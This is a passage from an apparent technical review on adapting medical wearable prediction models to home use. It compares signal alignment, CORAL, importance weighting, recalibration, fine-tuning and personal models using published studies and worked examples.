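The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. Koch and colleagues propose classifier tests as one way to do this, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a particular test for shift. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. It allows systems that continue to learn after release to change without a new assessment if the original assessment covered those changes.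 These parts of the Act had not begun to apply to medical devices by December 2026.

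## Correction without home outcomes: signal alignment and unsupervised adaptation

A developer who suspects that a model has lost accuracy at home would ideally collect outcomes there and retrain it. If outcomes are too slow or expensive to collect, the developer can instead adjust home sensor readings to resemble the training data, or retrain the model on training data adjusted to resemble home readings. Both methods are called unsupervised adaptation because they use sensor data from home but no outcomes. One such correction raised a hospital infection model from near chance to an AUROC of 0.74 on wearable data, but four other corrections left a stress model near chance among nurses.

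Each method works only if a particular assumption about the shift holds. The table runs roughly from the weakest assumption to the strongest.

| Method | What the developer does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Personal baseline | Expresses each reading as a change from the person's usual level | The person was well during the baseline period, and the disease changes the reading |
| Comparable moments | Uses only recordings made at rest or during sleep | The disease is detectable at those moments |
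| Matching distributions | Shifts and rescales each input | The two groups would give similar readings if measured in the same way |
| CORAL | Also matches the correlations between inputs | A linear transformation makes source readings imply the same risk as home readings |
| Importance weighting | Gives more weight to source recordings that resemble home | The same reading implies the same risk in both places, and the source includes every kind of home reading |

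### Personal baselines and comparable moments

A personal baseline replaces a reading with its distance from the same person's usual level:

z = (today's reading − personal mean) / personal standard deviation

Suppose two people each have an overnight heart rate of 60. One averages 52 with a standard deviation of 2, so z is +4, which could be a sign of illness. The other averages 70 with a standard deviation of 4, so z is −2.5. Comparing each person with their own baseline in this way also cancels a constant offset or change of scale in the sensor, because either one affects the baseline as much as today's reading.

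In *Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI*, Conroy, Silva and colleagues (2022) used a ten-day baseline in a warning system for US military personnel who wore Garmin watches and Oura rings. The baseline ended seven days before the current date, so the first days of an infection couldn't alter it.

This design can't detect a lasting condition. After 17 days of illness, the whole baseline window consists of ill days and z returns towards zero. A software update that raised every reading would make healthy people look ill for at least a week. Hospital patients also rarely have a recorded healthy period, so a model trained on their absolute readings can't use z-scores without further conversion.

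The measured benefit of baselining varies. The review *Artificial intelligence in infection surveillance* reports that standardising resting heart rate for differences between people predicted flu-like illness significantly better than fixed thresholds. In *Early adverse physiological event detection using commercial wearables*, Phipps, Passage and colleagues found a smaller gain for COVID-19 in ring data from more than 8,000 people, where baselining raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.739. Correcting errors in the self-reported training labels raised it to 0.740, and correcting the test labels as well raised it to 0.777. Most of the total improvement therefore came from changing the reference standard rather than the model.

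Restricting the data to comparable moments removes differences in activity. Conroy and colleagues used only data from sleep, which is probably more like lying in a hospital bed than a working day is. Requiring enough sleep data cut the number of infected people available for training and testing from 366 to 242, and the number of uninfected people from 2,994 to 1,782. Restriction can't help a model that needs data from activity, such as a fall detector.

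### Matching distributions

If a sensor's readings have a different average and spread at home, a developer can convert them to the source scale:

adjusted reading = source mean + (home reading − home mean) × (source standard deviation / home standard deviation)

Signal alignment is well suited to temperature. Conroy and colleagues built their first infection model from hospital data, but it transferred poorly, partly because hospitals measured core temperature and the ring measured skin temperature. Suppose core temperature averages 37.0°C in healthy people with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, while skin temperature averages 34.5°C with a standard deviation of 0.9°C. A skin reading of 35.4°C is one standard deviation above average, so it converts to 37.3°C, which is one standard deviation above the core average. Without the conversion, the hospital model would treat 35.4°C as a dangerously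 low core temperature.

The conversion is accurate for healthy people but may not be accurate during illness, and data from healthy people can't show whether it is. If an infection raises core temperature by 1.5°C but skin temperature by only 0.9°C, a patient with a core temperature of 38.5°C will have a converted reading of 37.3°C.

The adjustment also depends on whose readings the developer matches. Suppose heart rate averages 80 in uninfected hospital patients and 95 in infected ones, and half the patients in the source data are infected. At home, the averages are 60 and 75, and 1% of people are infected. The correct adjustment is to add 20 to every home reading, which the developer would get by matching uninfected people at home with uninfected hospital patients. Matching the averages of the two whole groups would instead add 27.35, because infection is much more common in the hospital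 data. An average uninfected wearer would then have an adjusted heart rate of 87.35, almost halfway between the averages for uninfected and infected hospital patients.

A developer who knows the physical cause of a shift can use a narrower set of adjustments. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) corrects for motion sensors worn the wrong way round or on the other wrist. A box-shaped sensor fits its strap in at most 24 orientations. For example, turning a phone in a pocket 180 degrees about its vertical axis changes the sign of the readings on the other two axes.

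REFIT first compares the user's data with the training data on simple statistics, including average acceleration, which depends mainly on gravity. It fits several types of transformation to half of the user's recordings and chooses the type that removes most of the mismatch in the other half. It then applies the best transformation of that type without changing the model's weights. If a user's statistics are already within the normal range, it makes no correction.

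On ten public datasets, REFIT restored most of the accuracy lost when sensors were reattached, and it outperformed general adaptation methods on each. The task was activity recognition, so the result may not hold for patients who move unusually. For instance, chest sensor data from a bedridden patient could look like data from an upright person whose sensor has turned.

### CORAL

Matching each input separately can leave the relationships between inputs unmatched. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, also matches their covariance, which describes how inputs vary together. It first appeared in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015). Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe the procedure:

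1. Standardise every input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the covariance matrices C_S for the source and C_T for the target.
3. Whiten the source data, which removes their correlations, by multiplying them by C_S^(−1/2).
4. Multiply the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives the source data the target's covariance.
5. Train the model on the transformed source data with their original outcomes.

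Suppose heart rate and movement have a correlation of 0.8 in the clinic, where patients follow an exercise protocol, and 0.2 at home. If both inputs are one standard deviation above average in a clinic recording, CORAL changes the values from (1, 1) to (0.82, 0.82). A recording with a high heart rate and little movement goes from (1, −1) to (2, −2). That combination is rare in the clinic, so CORAL stretches it to match the wider range at home. Sun and colleagues add 1 to each variance in both covariance matrices for stability. This makes the transformation milder, so the second recording would move only to (1.22, −1.22).

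Each transformed recording keeps its clinic outcome. If a high heart rate with little movement indicates illness in the clinic but anxiety at home, the model will learn the wrong relationship even when CORAL matches the covariances perfectly. CORAL also requires the original training data, although for a linear model a developer can make the equivalent change to its weights.

### Importance weighting

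Importance weighting leaves the readings alone and changes how much each source recording counts in training. The weight is:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

In the earlier example, 90% of clinic recordings and 30% of home recordings were made at rest. Each resting clinic recording therefore gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, and each active one gets 0.70 / 0.10 = 7. The weighted clinic data have the same mix of activity as the home data. In practice, a developer can estimate the weights with a classifier, as Cai and colleagues do.

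Large weights make the results less precise. If the clinic supplied 1,000 recordings, the 100 active ones would carry 70% of the total weight, and the weighted sample would be about as informative as 200 equally weighted recordings. If the clinic had no active recordings, weighting could not make up for their absence.

Weighting is designed for covariate shift, so it does not suit most changes of sensor. For example, a temperature of 36°C implies something different on the skin than in the body's core. Even under covariate shift, weighting may do little for a flexible model that already fits both resting and active recordings well. It helps most when the model is so simple that it must fit one at the expense of the other.

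### Choosing a method without outcomes

A correction that suits one kind of shift can do harm under another. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 adaptation methods on simulated and real data. The table gives accuracy on three of the simulated shifts, with a range for importance weighting that covers seven versions of the method.

| Simulated shift | No adaptation | CORAL | Importance weighting | Trained on target outcomes |
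|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prevalence shift | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.93 |
| Changed relationship between inputs and outcome | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.82 |

CORAL helped only with the last shift, where transforming the inputs could largely restore the relationship. It did harm under prevalence shift for the same reason as in the heart-rate example. Importance weighting usually made little difference in these simulations, though it helped significantly under covariate shift when Lalou and colleagues used a linear model.

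The real data included brain–computer interface signals, which a model had to sort into four classes. CORAL raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.62, close to the 0.64 of a model trained on target outcomes. So adaptation can recover much of the accuracy lost on biological signals, at least when the target data contain enough information.

Many methods also have settings to choose, and a developer without target outcomes can't check which settings are most accurate. One substitute for this check is circular validation. The developer adapts a model to the target, uses it to predict the target outcomes, and then treats these predictions as labels to adapt a second model back to the source. The true source outcomes are known, so the developer can score how well the second model predicts them. This score had a correlation of 0.71 with true target accuracy, the highest of the substitutes tested. But when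 the score was close to 1, target accuracy could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0.

Tang checks each correction with average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues. If the estimated accuracy is low, REFIT prompts the user to put the sensor back on properly. The estimate separated successful from failed corrections far better when computed after the correction than before it. Because it is based on confidence, however, it could miss a change in what the readings indicate.

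### From hospital infections to COVID-19 in wearers

Feng, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *An infection prediction model developed from inpatient data*, tested whether a hospital model could detect a new disease in people outside hospital. The model predated COVID-19 and predicted hospital-acquired infections. If such a model could be adapted quickly, health services could start wearable monitoring in an outbreak before there were enough cases to train a new model.

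The model had an AUROC of 0.52 for COVID-19 when applied directly to wearable data from US military personnel. Feng and colleagues then controlled for contextual effects and applied a transformation learned without outcomes from a small set of data from healthy wearers. AUROC rose to 0.74, and the model detected infections an average of two days before a diagnostic test.

The result is encouraging because the transformation required no COVID-19 cases. But the 0.74 reflects both changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. If most of the benefit came from the context control, a developer could get much of it just by selecting suitable recordings. The average lead time is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, as in the COVID-RED trial.

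Conroy and colleagues' earlier system gives a rough idea of what was possible with wearable data. Its final model, trained on wearers' own COVID-19 cases, had an AUROC of 0.82. At a threshold that caught 60% of infections, it wrongly flagged 11% of uninfected people over 14 days. However, the 0.82 came from 128 infected people who all had symptoms and 1,415 uninfected people who had none, which makes the task easier. It therefore can't be treated as the maximum for the adapted hospital model, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.82 doesn't reliably measure what home outcomes would add.

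Five of the seven people who wrote the 2025 study worked for Philips, which had developed the original infection algorithm, and a sixth had previously worked there. The seventh worked for Banner Health, which supplied some of the hospital data. The US Department of Defense paid for the study, but Feng and colleagues report that it had no role in the design or analysis. The Banner and military data are not public, so the result is difficult for outsiders to check.

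### From laboratory stress to nurses at work

Kwon and colleagues tested unsupervised adaptation on the three wristband datasets described earlier: WESAD (15 people), Stress-Predict (35 people) and hospital nurses (15 people). They trained on two datasets and tested on the third, using recordings divided into 64-second windows. Six of the eight inputs described skin conductance, which rises briefly when a person sweats. The other two were the slopes of skin temperature and heart rate. Kwon and colleagues left out average levels because they thought these were unlikely to transfer.

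They tried CORAL, importance weighting, subspace alignment and transfer component analysis. Subspace alignment finds the main directions in which the source data vary and rotates them onto those of the target data. Transfer component analysis learns a transformation that reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between the two datasets. The simplest comparison was a count of skin-conductance rises, which required no training.

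| AUROC when tested on | WESAD | Stress-Predict | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of skin-conductance rises | 0.897 | 0.563 | 0.553 |
| Logistic regression, no adaptation | 0.890 | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| CORAL | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.542 |
| Importance weighting | 0.897 | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| Subspace alignment, best setting | 0.895 | 0.567 | 0.574 |
| Transfer component analysis, best setting | 0.865 | 0.565 | 0.571 |

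No method made the nurse predictions useful. Subspace alignment scored between 0.538 and 0.574 across all settings, and the 95% interval for its best result, 0.431 to 0.707, includes chance. Even the 0.574 is optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues chose the settings of the last two methods using the test outcomes, to find the best result these methods could achieve. At a fixed threshold, the unadapted logistic regression flagged 58% of the nurses' stress windows and 54% of their other windows.

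Much of the small remaining signal seems to have come from differences between situations. When Kwon and colleagues compared only windows with similar amounts of movement, the logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.541 to 0.499. Selecting quiet moments didn't help either. The skin-conductance count scored 0.476 in the third of nurse windows with the least movement.

Adding four measures of wrist movement improved logistic regression within every dataset but made it worse whenever it moved to a new one:

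| AUROC of logistic regression, without and with movement | WESAD | Stress-Predict | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same dataset | 0.876 → 0.898 | 0.628 → 0.681 | 0.450 → 0.468 |
| New dataset | 0.890 → 0.836 | 0.564 → 0.520 | 0.541 → 0.519 |

Movement was a good sign of stress in WESAD's standing task but not in Stress-Predict's seated ones, so it mainly indicated which task people were doing. This made it useful for predicting stress in new people following the same protocol, but misleading elsewhere. CORAL and importance weighting can't correct this kind of change in how movement relates to stress, because it can't be detected from unlabelled inputs.

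Kwon and colleagues also tested whether outcomes from the nurses would solve the problem. They added labelled data from eight nurses to the two source datasets and tested on the other seven, repeating this with 20 random selections. AUROC rose by only 0.029 on average (SD 0.024), even though the source data did not outnumber the new labels. Eight nurses would contribute about 4,900 windows on average, compared with 3,979 from the other two datasets. Adaptation without outcomes is unlikely to do much better.

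Results from *EmoPhone*, the three-wave dataset described earlier, suggest that the difficulty isn't confined to nurses. The task was to predict students' stress and mood in daily life. Unsupervised adaptation improved a basic neural network on new people within a wave, but the gains were less reliable between waves, where no adapted model beat ordinary models built from decision trees.

### Weak signals or poor labels?

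The nurses' stress may have had little effect on the wristband signals, or the labels may have been too poor to show the effect. Either would produce an AUROC near 0.5, and the nurse data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An algorithm picked out possible stress events, and nurses rated these in a survey at the end of the shift. They could add events that the algorithm had missed, but nobody did. One label could cover several hours and combine a tense conversation, heavy lifting and general tiredness.

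This procedure may also have made the task harder. If the algorithm selected events because their signals looked stressful, even events that the nurses rated as free of stress would tend to have stressful-looking signals. It would then be hard for a model using the same signals to distinguish the two groups, even if the labels were correct and stress had a clear effect on the body. Kwon and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

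The study tested whether heart rate could explain the results by matching stress and non-stress windows from the same person with similar heart rates. In WESAD, skin conductance and temperature still gave an AUROC of 0.935 after matching, so heart rate alone didn't account for the laboratory signal. Among nurses, the AUROC was 0.548. Neither heart rate nor any other signal added anything there, so the test couldn't identify the cause.

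The poor performance within the nurse data could also hide a weak real signal in the physiology. Logistic regression scored 0.450 on held-out nurses, but when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the labels within each nurse, the same kind of test gave about 0.30 instead of the expected 0.50. Some nurses reported stress far more often than others. Leaving out a nurse who often reported stress lowers the average stress rate in the training data, so the model gives that nurse lower scores.

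### Why did one correction work and the other fail?

The two studies differ in almost everything, including the disease or state, the sensors, the people and the labels. Several explanations fit, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wearables detect infection better than they detect nurses' stress | AUROC was 0.82 with training on wearers' own infections, while labels from eight nurses barely helped | Partly tested, but the two results used different tasks and labels |
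| The hospital model mainly needed a change of level and scale | Skin and core temperature have different scales | Plausible, but the 0.74 also includes context control |
| Controlling for context removed most of the noise | Conroy and colleagues found activity data very important for getting a clean signal | Plausible, but the 0.74 also includes the transformation |
| A healthy reference group made the adjustment more accurate | Stress made up 25% and 33% of the laboratory windows but 80% of the nurses' | Untested in nurses |
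| Better labels made the recovery visible | COVID-19 cases had diagnostic tests, while nurses relied on memory | Untested |

The first explanation has the most support, because no adaptation can supply information that the sensors didn't record. Infection also lasts for days, so a model can combine several nights of data, whereas a stressful event may last only minutes.

The two studies also started with different inputs. Feng and colleagues' score of 0.52 came from applying a hospital model to raw wearable readings, so even a simple change of scale could have produced a large gain. Kwon and colleagues had already removed average levels from their inputs, and all three of their datasets came from the same model of wristband. CORAL may therefore have had none of the simplest mismatches left to correct, so its failure to help doesn't show that correcting raw readings is useless.

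Researchers could test the untested explanations fairly easily. They could record nurses during calm periods off shift and use these data as the reference group, as Feng and colleagues did with healthy wearers. They could also ask nurses to rate their stress at the time, as Kwon and colleagues recommend, and test the transformation with both kinds of label. For infection, they could apply context control and the transformation separately to data from the same wearers. If either alone reached about 0.74, developers would know which step to copy.

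## Correction with home outcomes: recalibration, fine-tuning and personal models

Outcomes from home let a developer correct a model without assuming what kind of shift occurred, but they are expensive to collect. Recalibration uses them to fit one or two parameters, while fine-tuning can change millions. A method that changes more of the model can correct more kinds of shift, but it also overfits more easily to the few people who supplied outcomes.

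All these methods also copy errors in the labels. In the earlier example, the diary included only 70 of the 100 real seizures in 1,000 periods. A model corrected to match that diary would predict an average risk of 7% instead of 10%.

### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks:

logit(p') = a + b logit(p)

Here p is the original risk, p' is the corrected risk, and logit(p) is the log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. The developer estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression to home outcomes, with logit(p) as the only input. Intercept recalibration fixes b at 1 and estimates only a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The prevalence correction also does this, but calculates the factor from two disease rates. Logistic recalibration estimates b as well. A value of b below 1 pulls the risks closer together, which helps if the model's predictions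 are too extreme.

Suppose a clinic model gives 300 home users one of three risks, with 100 people at each:

| Risk from the clinic model | Cases at home | After intercept recalibration | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 of 100 | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 18 of 100 | 15% | 18% |
| 80% | 34 of 100 | 42% | 34% |

Intercept recalibration gets the total number of cases right but makes the low risks too low and leaves the high risks too high. Logistic recalibration, with a = −1.5 and b = 0.6, corrects the total, the low risks and the high risks. AUROC is 0.67 before and after either correction, because any positive b keeps people in the same order. For the same reason, recalibration can't fix a model that ranks people no better than chance, such as the hospital infection model on raw wearable data. The estimate of b would be close to zero, and everyone would get roughly the average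 risk.

The number of events limits how precisely a developer can estimate a and b. When risks are low and each event comes from a different person, the standard error of a is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. The 95% interval for the odds multiplier is then 0.65 to 1.55 times the estimate with 20 events, and 0.82 to 1.22 times with 100. If the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, b has about the same standard error as a, so with 20 events a true b of 1 could be estimated as 0.6 or 1.4. When recalibration overfits, a and b change markedly if the developer leaves out a few people.

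Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, tested these trade-offs in simulations that combined data from a target population and a related one. Intercept recalibration performed poorly when the relationship between predictors and outcome had changed. Logistic recalibration often did better than a new model built from target data alone, but its calibration was less stable. Importance weighting, which here used outcomes from both populations, was the most consistent method when the type of shift was unknown.

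Refitting all the coefficients may improve a model little more than recalibration does. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested both on a model that predicts the outcome of early pregnancies whose location is unclear. In data from other places, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.286 for the original model, 0.278 after intercept recalibration, 0.267 after logistic recalibration and 0.266 after refitting. Logistic recalibration achieved about 95% of the improvement from refitting, although a formal test still favoured refitting. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, strategies that could refit the model never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data.

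These results come from models whose inputs kept their meaning. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models* explains that logistic recalibration assumes the predictors keep similar effects relative to one another. A new sensor can break that assumption by making one input noisier than the others.

### Fine-tuning a neural network

If a model ranks people badly at home, the developer has to change how the model uses its inputs. In a neural network, the earlier layers turn a recording into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a prediction. Retraining only the last layer changes the weight given to each number. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so the network can also learn to recognise a differently shaped signal.

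*Deep transfer learning for automated single-lead EEG sleep staging* (Van Der Aar, Van Den Ende and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with using the original model unchanged and with training a new one from scratch on target data. The original model learned five sleep stages from 94 healthy people, using an EEG channel between the front of the scalp and the mastoid. The eight target datasets covered four groups of people, each with two channels, the original one and one between the left and right sides of the front of the scalp. The table gives kappa for the six patient datasets. In REM sleep behaviour disorder, people act out their dreams because their muscles don't relax as usual.

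| Target dataset | People | Unchanged | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea, same channel | 60 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Insomnia, same channel | 60 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| REM sleep behaviour disorder, same channel | 22 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Sleep apnoea, new channel | 60 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Insomnia, new channel | 60 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| REM sleep behaviour disorder, new channel | 22 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

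The two datasets of healthy people had no fine-tuned model because the original model had already been trained on healthy people at the same clinic. On these datasets, the unchanged model scored 0.84 with the original channel and 0.53 with the new one. A model trained from scratch on the new channel scored 0.77.

Retraining was unnecessary when moving from healthy people to patients with apnoea or insomnia, but necessary in every group when the channel changed. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch only in the two smallest datasets, where both methods used about 18 people for training. In the larger datasets, fine-tuning on 24 people matched training from scratch on 48. Van Der Aar and colleagues didn't train from scratch on only 24 people, so they haven't directly shown that fine-tuning saves labels, but it probably does, given its advantage in the smallest datasets.

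Fine-tuning on very few people can give most of the benefit. On the new channel, using six people gave 71 to 83% of the improvement from using all 18 or 24. Deciding when to stop training took another two to six people. The error on these additional people reached its minimum after 5 to 35 rounds of training and then rose, while the network kept fitting the people it was learning from more closely. The rise came sooner with fewer people. Van Der Aar and colleagues limited this overfitting by making each adjustment to the network a tenth of its original size.

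They got their best results by adjusting every layer, but they cite a similar network for which retraining only the last layer worked best after a change of channel. Developers therefore can't assume that the same choice suits every model.

All the recordings were made with standard electrodes at one sleep clinic, so the study tests a change of channel but not a move to the home. Fine-tuning helped in the Oxford home study, but labels from eight nurses barely improved the stress model.

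Fine-tuning on one type of patient is an intermediate option. Tallal and colleagues describe a study of 100 people in which 35 of 37 sleep models fine-tuned to groups defined by age, sex or apnoea severity did better than the pooled model.

Fine-tuning, early stopping and final testing must each use a separate group of people, because any overlap inflates the score, as it did in older activity-recognition studies.

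### Choosing what to retrain

A developer with several possible starting models must use the same few labels to choose one and to decide how much of it to retrain. *AutoAdapt*, by Wang and colleagues, tests this on intensive care data. The starting models were trained on one hospital database and adapted to two others. One target database supplied 32 cases and 32 non-cases for each task, and the other supplied only one to six cases. The table compares ways of adapting the models, including LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

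| Method | Weights trained | Preferred number of cases | Mean AUROC, 32 cases | Mean AUROC, 1–6 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer | About 500 | 4 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LoRA | 197,121 | 8 | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.8 million | 20 | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| AutoAdapt | Varies | – | 0.701 | 0.877 |

With 32 cases (each case is a different patient), changing the inner layers raised AUROC by about 0.10 compared with retraining only the last layer. With one to six cases, it made almost no difference. The preferred numbers are thresholds that Wang and colleagues built into their method, so they are a reason for caution, not a measured requirement.

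Picking the option that scores best on a few patients is risky. With 5 cases and 15 non-cases, the estimated AUROC of a model whose true AUROC is 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.15. If ten such models had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 0.84. In practice, the errors vary less between models because all are tested on the same patients, but the top model may still rank first by chance. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring option was often worse than always using one fixed method.

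AutoAdapt instead combines several options. It gives more weight to starting models trained on a similar clinical problem or similar signals, and it checks whether an option's advantage holds when any one case is left out. If the evidence is weak, it uses a preset default. In an experiment that varied the number of cases, it always kept the default with one case and beat two fixed methods with four or more.

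The improvement from 0.655 to 0.701 with 32 cases is plausible. The average AUROC of 0.877 is much harder to believe, since no competing method averaged above 0.585 on the same patients. For one task, predicting death, AutoAdapt had only one or two deaths to learn from. It requires at least four for any retraining, yet its reported AUROC was 0.847. Wang and colleagues also used this database to develop the method, and the test groups contained only 6 to 24 cases per task. The result needs confirmation on a database that wasn't used to design the method. Neither target included data from home.

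### Few-shot and meta-learning

Few-shot methods aim to learn from a handful of labelled examples. Many of them use meta-learning, in which a developer has the model practise adapting on a large dataset before it meets the real target. Amirshahi, Toosi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-learning method with reduced data requirements*, developed one called MetaWearS for detecting seizures from EEG and atrial fibrillation from ECG. It works as follows:

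1. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers.
2. The method averages these lists over a few labelled recordings of each class. Each average is called a prototype.
3. It compares a new recording with every prototype and gives the nearest class the highest probability. The probability of a class is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance to its prototype.
4. During practice, the prototypes come from some patients and the test recordings from others. Training adjusts the network so that the test recordings fall near the right prototype.

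If a recording's squared distance to the atrial fibrillation prototype is 1 and its squared distance to the normal prototype is 3, its probability of atrial fibrillation is e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)) = 88%.

The network is trained on hospital data, then fine-tuned in the same way on a small amount of target data. For seizures, AUROC was 0.703 after fine-tuning on one target patient, 0.868 after three and 0.877 after five. For atrial fibrillation, AUROC was 0.93 with 25 minutes of labelled ECG; with 5 minutes, the paper reports both 0.82 and 0.89 in different places. A smaller network trained from scratch stayed below 0.80 even with 90 minutes, so training on the hospital data helped.

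MetaWearS can also update a device already in use by recalculating only the prototypes. This requires over 400 times less energy than sending the device a new network, but it improves the model less. Adding 16 minutes of labelled EEG from two new patients raised the seizure model's AUROC from 0.703 to 0.756, while fine-tuning on three patients from the start had given 0.868.

One new labelled example of each class slightly lowered AUROC, but three or more raised it. Amirshahi and colleagues explain that one unusual recording can pull a prototype away from the rest of its class. Averaging examples reduces this error, and four independent examples halve it.

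MetaWearS has had little testing outside hospitals. The seizure data came entirely from hospitals, and the wearable ECGs came from hospital patients in Tehran. MetaWearS's median improvement over an unadapted model was 0.29 for atrial fibrillation, where the device had changed, but 0.027 for seizures. Noise at home could undo much of that benefit. When Amirshahi and colleagues added artificial noise with about 1/300 of the signal's power, the atrial fibrillation model's AUROC fell from 0.93 to about 0.76.

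### A model for each person

People differ in how they walk, sleep and respond to stress, so a model fitted to one person might outperform a shared one. Training it from scratch rarely works with the amount of data one person can label. *Uncertainty quantification in neural-network based pain intensity estimation* describes 87 personal models whose 95% prediction intervals spanned 78% of the pain scale on average, and attributes this width mainly to the shortage of data per person. Fine-tuning a shared model usually works better. In *Generalize Then Personalize* (2026), which forecasts heart rate in people marching with heavy packs, fine-tuning gave lower average errors than training from scratch. But with very few labels, fine-tuning also tends to overfit, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026).

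*From Lab to Real World* (Stojchevska, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2023) tested personal fine-tuning on 18 people who wore a wristband in daily life and labelled their activities in a phone app. The original model was trained on data from ten people whom researchers had filmed doing each activity for one minute, and it was 100% accurate on held-out people from that group. The table gives the model's balanced accuracy at recognising four activities in daily life.

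| Training data | Labels from the wearer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed activities | None | 62% |
| Filmed activities, then the wearer | Up to 7 minutes | 70% |
| Filmed activities, then the wearer | Up to 35 minutes | 79% |
| Other people's daily life | None | 84% |

Fine-tuning on personal labels recovered much of the lost accuracy, but a model trained on data from other people's daily lives was more accurate without any personal labels. Fine-tuning also made the model less accurate for four participants, possibly because some of their labels were wrong or unrepresentative. When Stojchevska and colleagues instead personalised the daily-life model and added a fifth activity, average balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and accuracy improved at least slightly for every participant.

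A personal model needs adaptation and test data from the same person, recorded at different times. In this study, a two-minute gap separated the two sets for each activity. The gap prevents windows from overlapping, but both sets could still include parts of the same walk, with the strap in the same position. The model may also have learned each person's labelling habits, such as whether they count a stop at a red light as walking. Holding out whole days or weeks would be a stricter test.

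Personal models can also keep their accuracy when shared models lose it. *The Impact of Domain Shift on Predicting Perceived Sleep Quality from Wearables* (2025) covers two similar datasets of 10 and 16 people who rated their sleep for about a month. Moving a shared model from one dataset to the other lowered its accuracy by up to 18.5 percentage points. Personal models reached 64% and 66% accuracy after the same move, similar to their results within one dataset.

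However, the personal models needed a new rating after every night. The results reported for the move between datasets also compare them only with guesses that ignore the person's own ratings. A guess based on those ratings needs no sensor, and if someone rates 65% of nights as good, always predicting a good night is 65% accurate. A method that grouped similar nights recovered up to 13.5 points of the shared model's accuracy without using any ratings from the new users.

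### Does the gain justify the labels?

Comparing a model with a prediction of each person's own average is essential, but many studies leave this out. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) found that about 77% of the literature on monitoring mental wellbeing used comparisons that ignored the patient's usual state. For some measures of mood, predicting each patient's own average explains over 80% of the variation across the population. In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, personal models trained on 42 days of data were right 55 to 76% of the time on average, but consistently did worse than naive benchmarks.

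AUROC can hide the same problem. Recalibrating a shared model with a separate intercept for each person raises the predicted risks of people with frequent events relative to those of people with rare ones, so AUROC across the whole group may rise. But the order of each person's days stays the same, so the model is no better at telling them which days are risky. Measuring AUROC within each person and then averaging would show no improvement.

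Personal models are especially difficult to build for rare events. Someone who has one seizure a month would need 20 months to record 20 seizures. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* (Kairamkonda, Cherian and colleagues, 2026) used data from students who wore a smart ring and completed up to 84 daily surveys. Of the 197 students who reported a panic attack, only 39 had enough suitable data for a personal model. For most of the others, the training or test period contained only weeks followed by an attack or only weeks without one.

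Kairamkonda and colleagues trained models on each student's earlier surveys and tested them on the last block, which came weeks later. They divided the area under the precision–recall curve (a summary of positive predictive value across thresholds) by the value expected from chance, so 1 means no predictive ability. Personal logistic regressions scored 1.17 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.25), and a shared model scored 0.99. The gain is small, and the other three types of personal model were not significantly better than chance. Eight students had a combined score of 2.26, but the researchers identified them by their test results, so nobody yet knows whether such students can be recognised in advance.

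Starting everyone on a shared model and introducing personal corrections gradually can limit the burden. *SePA* (2025), a health-coaching system, switches to a personal model after more than 15 days of labels. A weighted average of the shared and personal estimates avoids the sudden switch. If people's true log-odds of an event vary around the shared model's prediction with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate from one person's data has a standard error of about 1/√n after n events, the best weight for the personal estimate is roughly n / (n + 1). That is half the weight after one event and 80% after four. This works for a personal intercept because it is a single number, but a personal neural network would need far more data.

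### When illness becomes the baseline

A personal baseline can reveal a change that population norms miss. *Is It You or Your Environment?* (2026) makes this case for heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which is often lower under strain. If a person's variability fell by 30%, from 75 milliseconds to about 52, it would still be within a normal range of 40 to 80.

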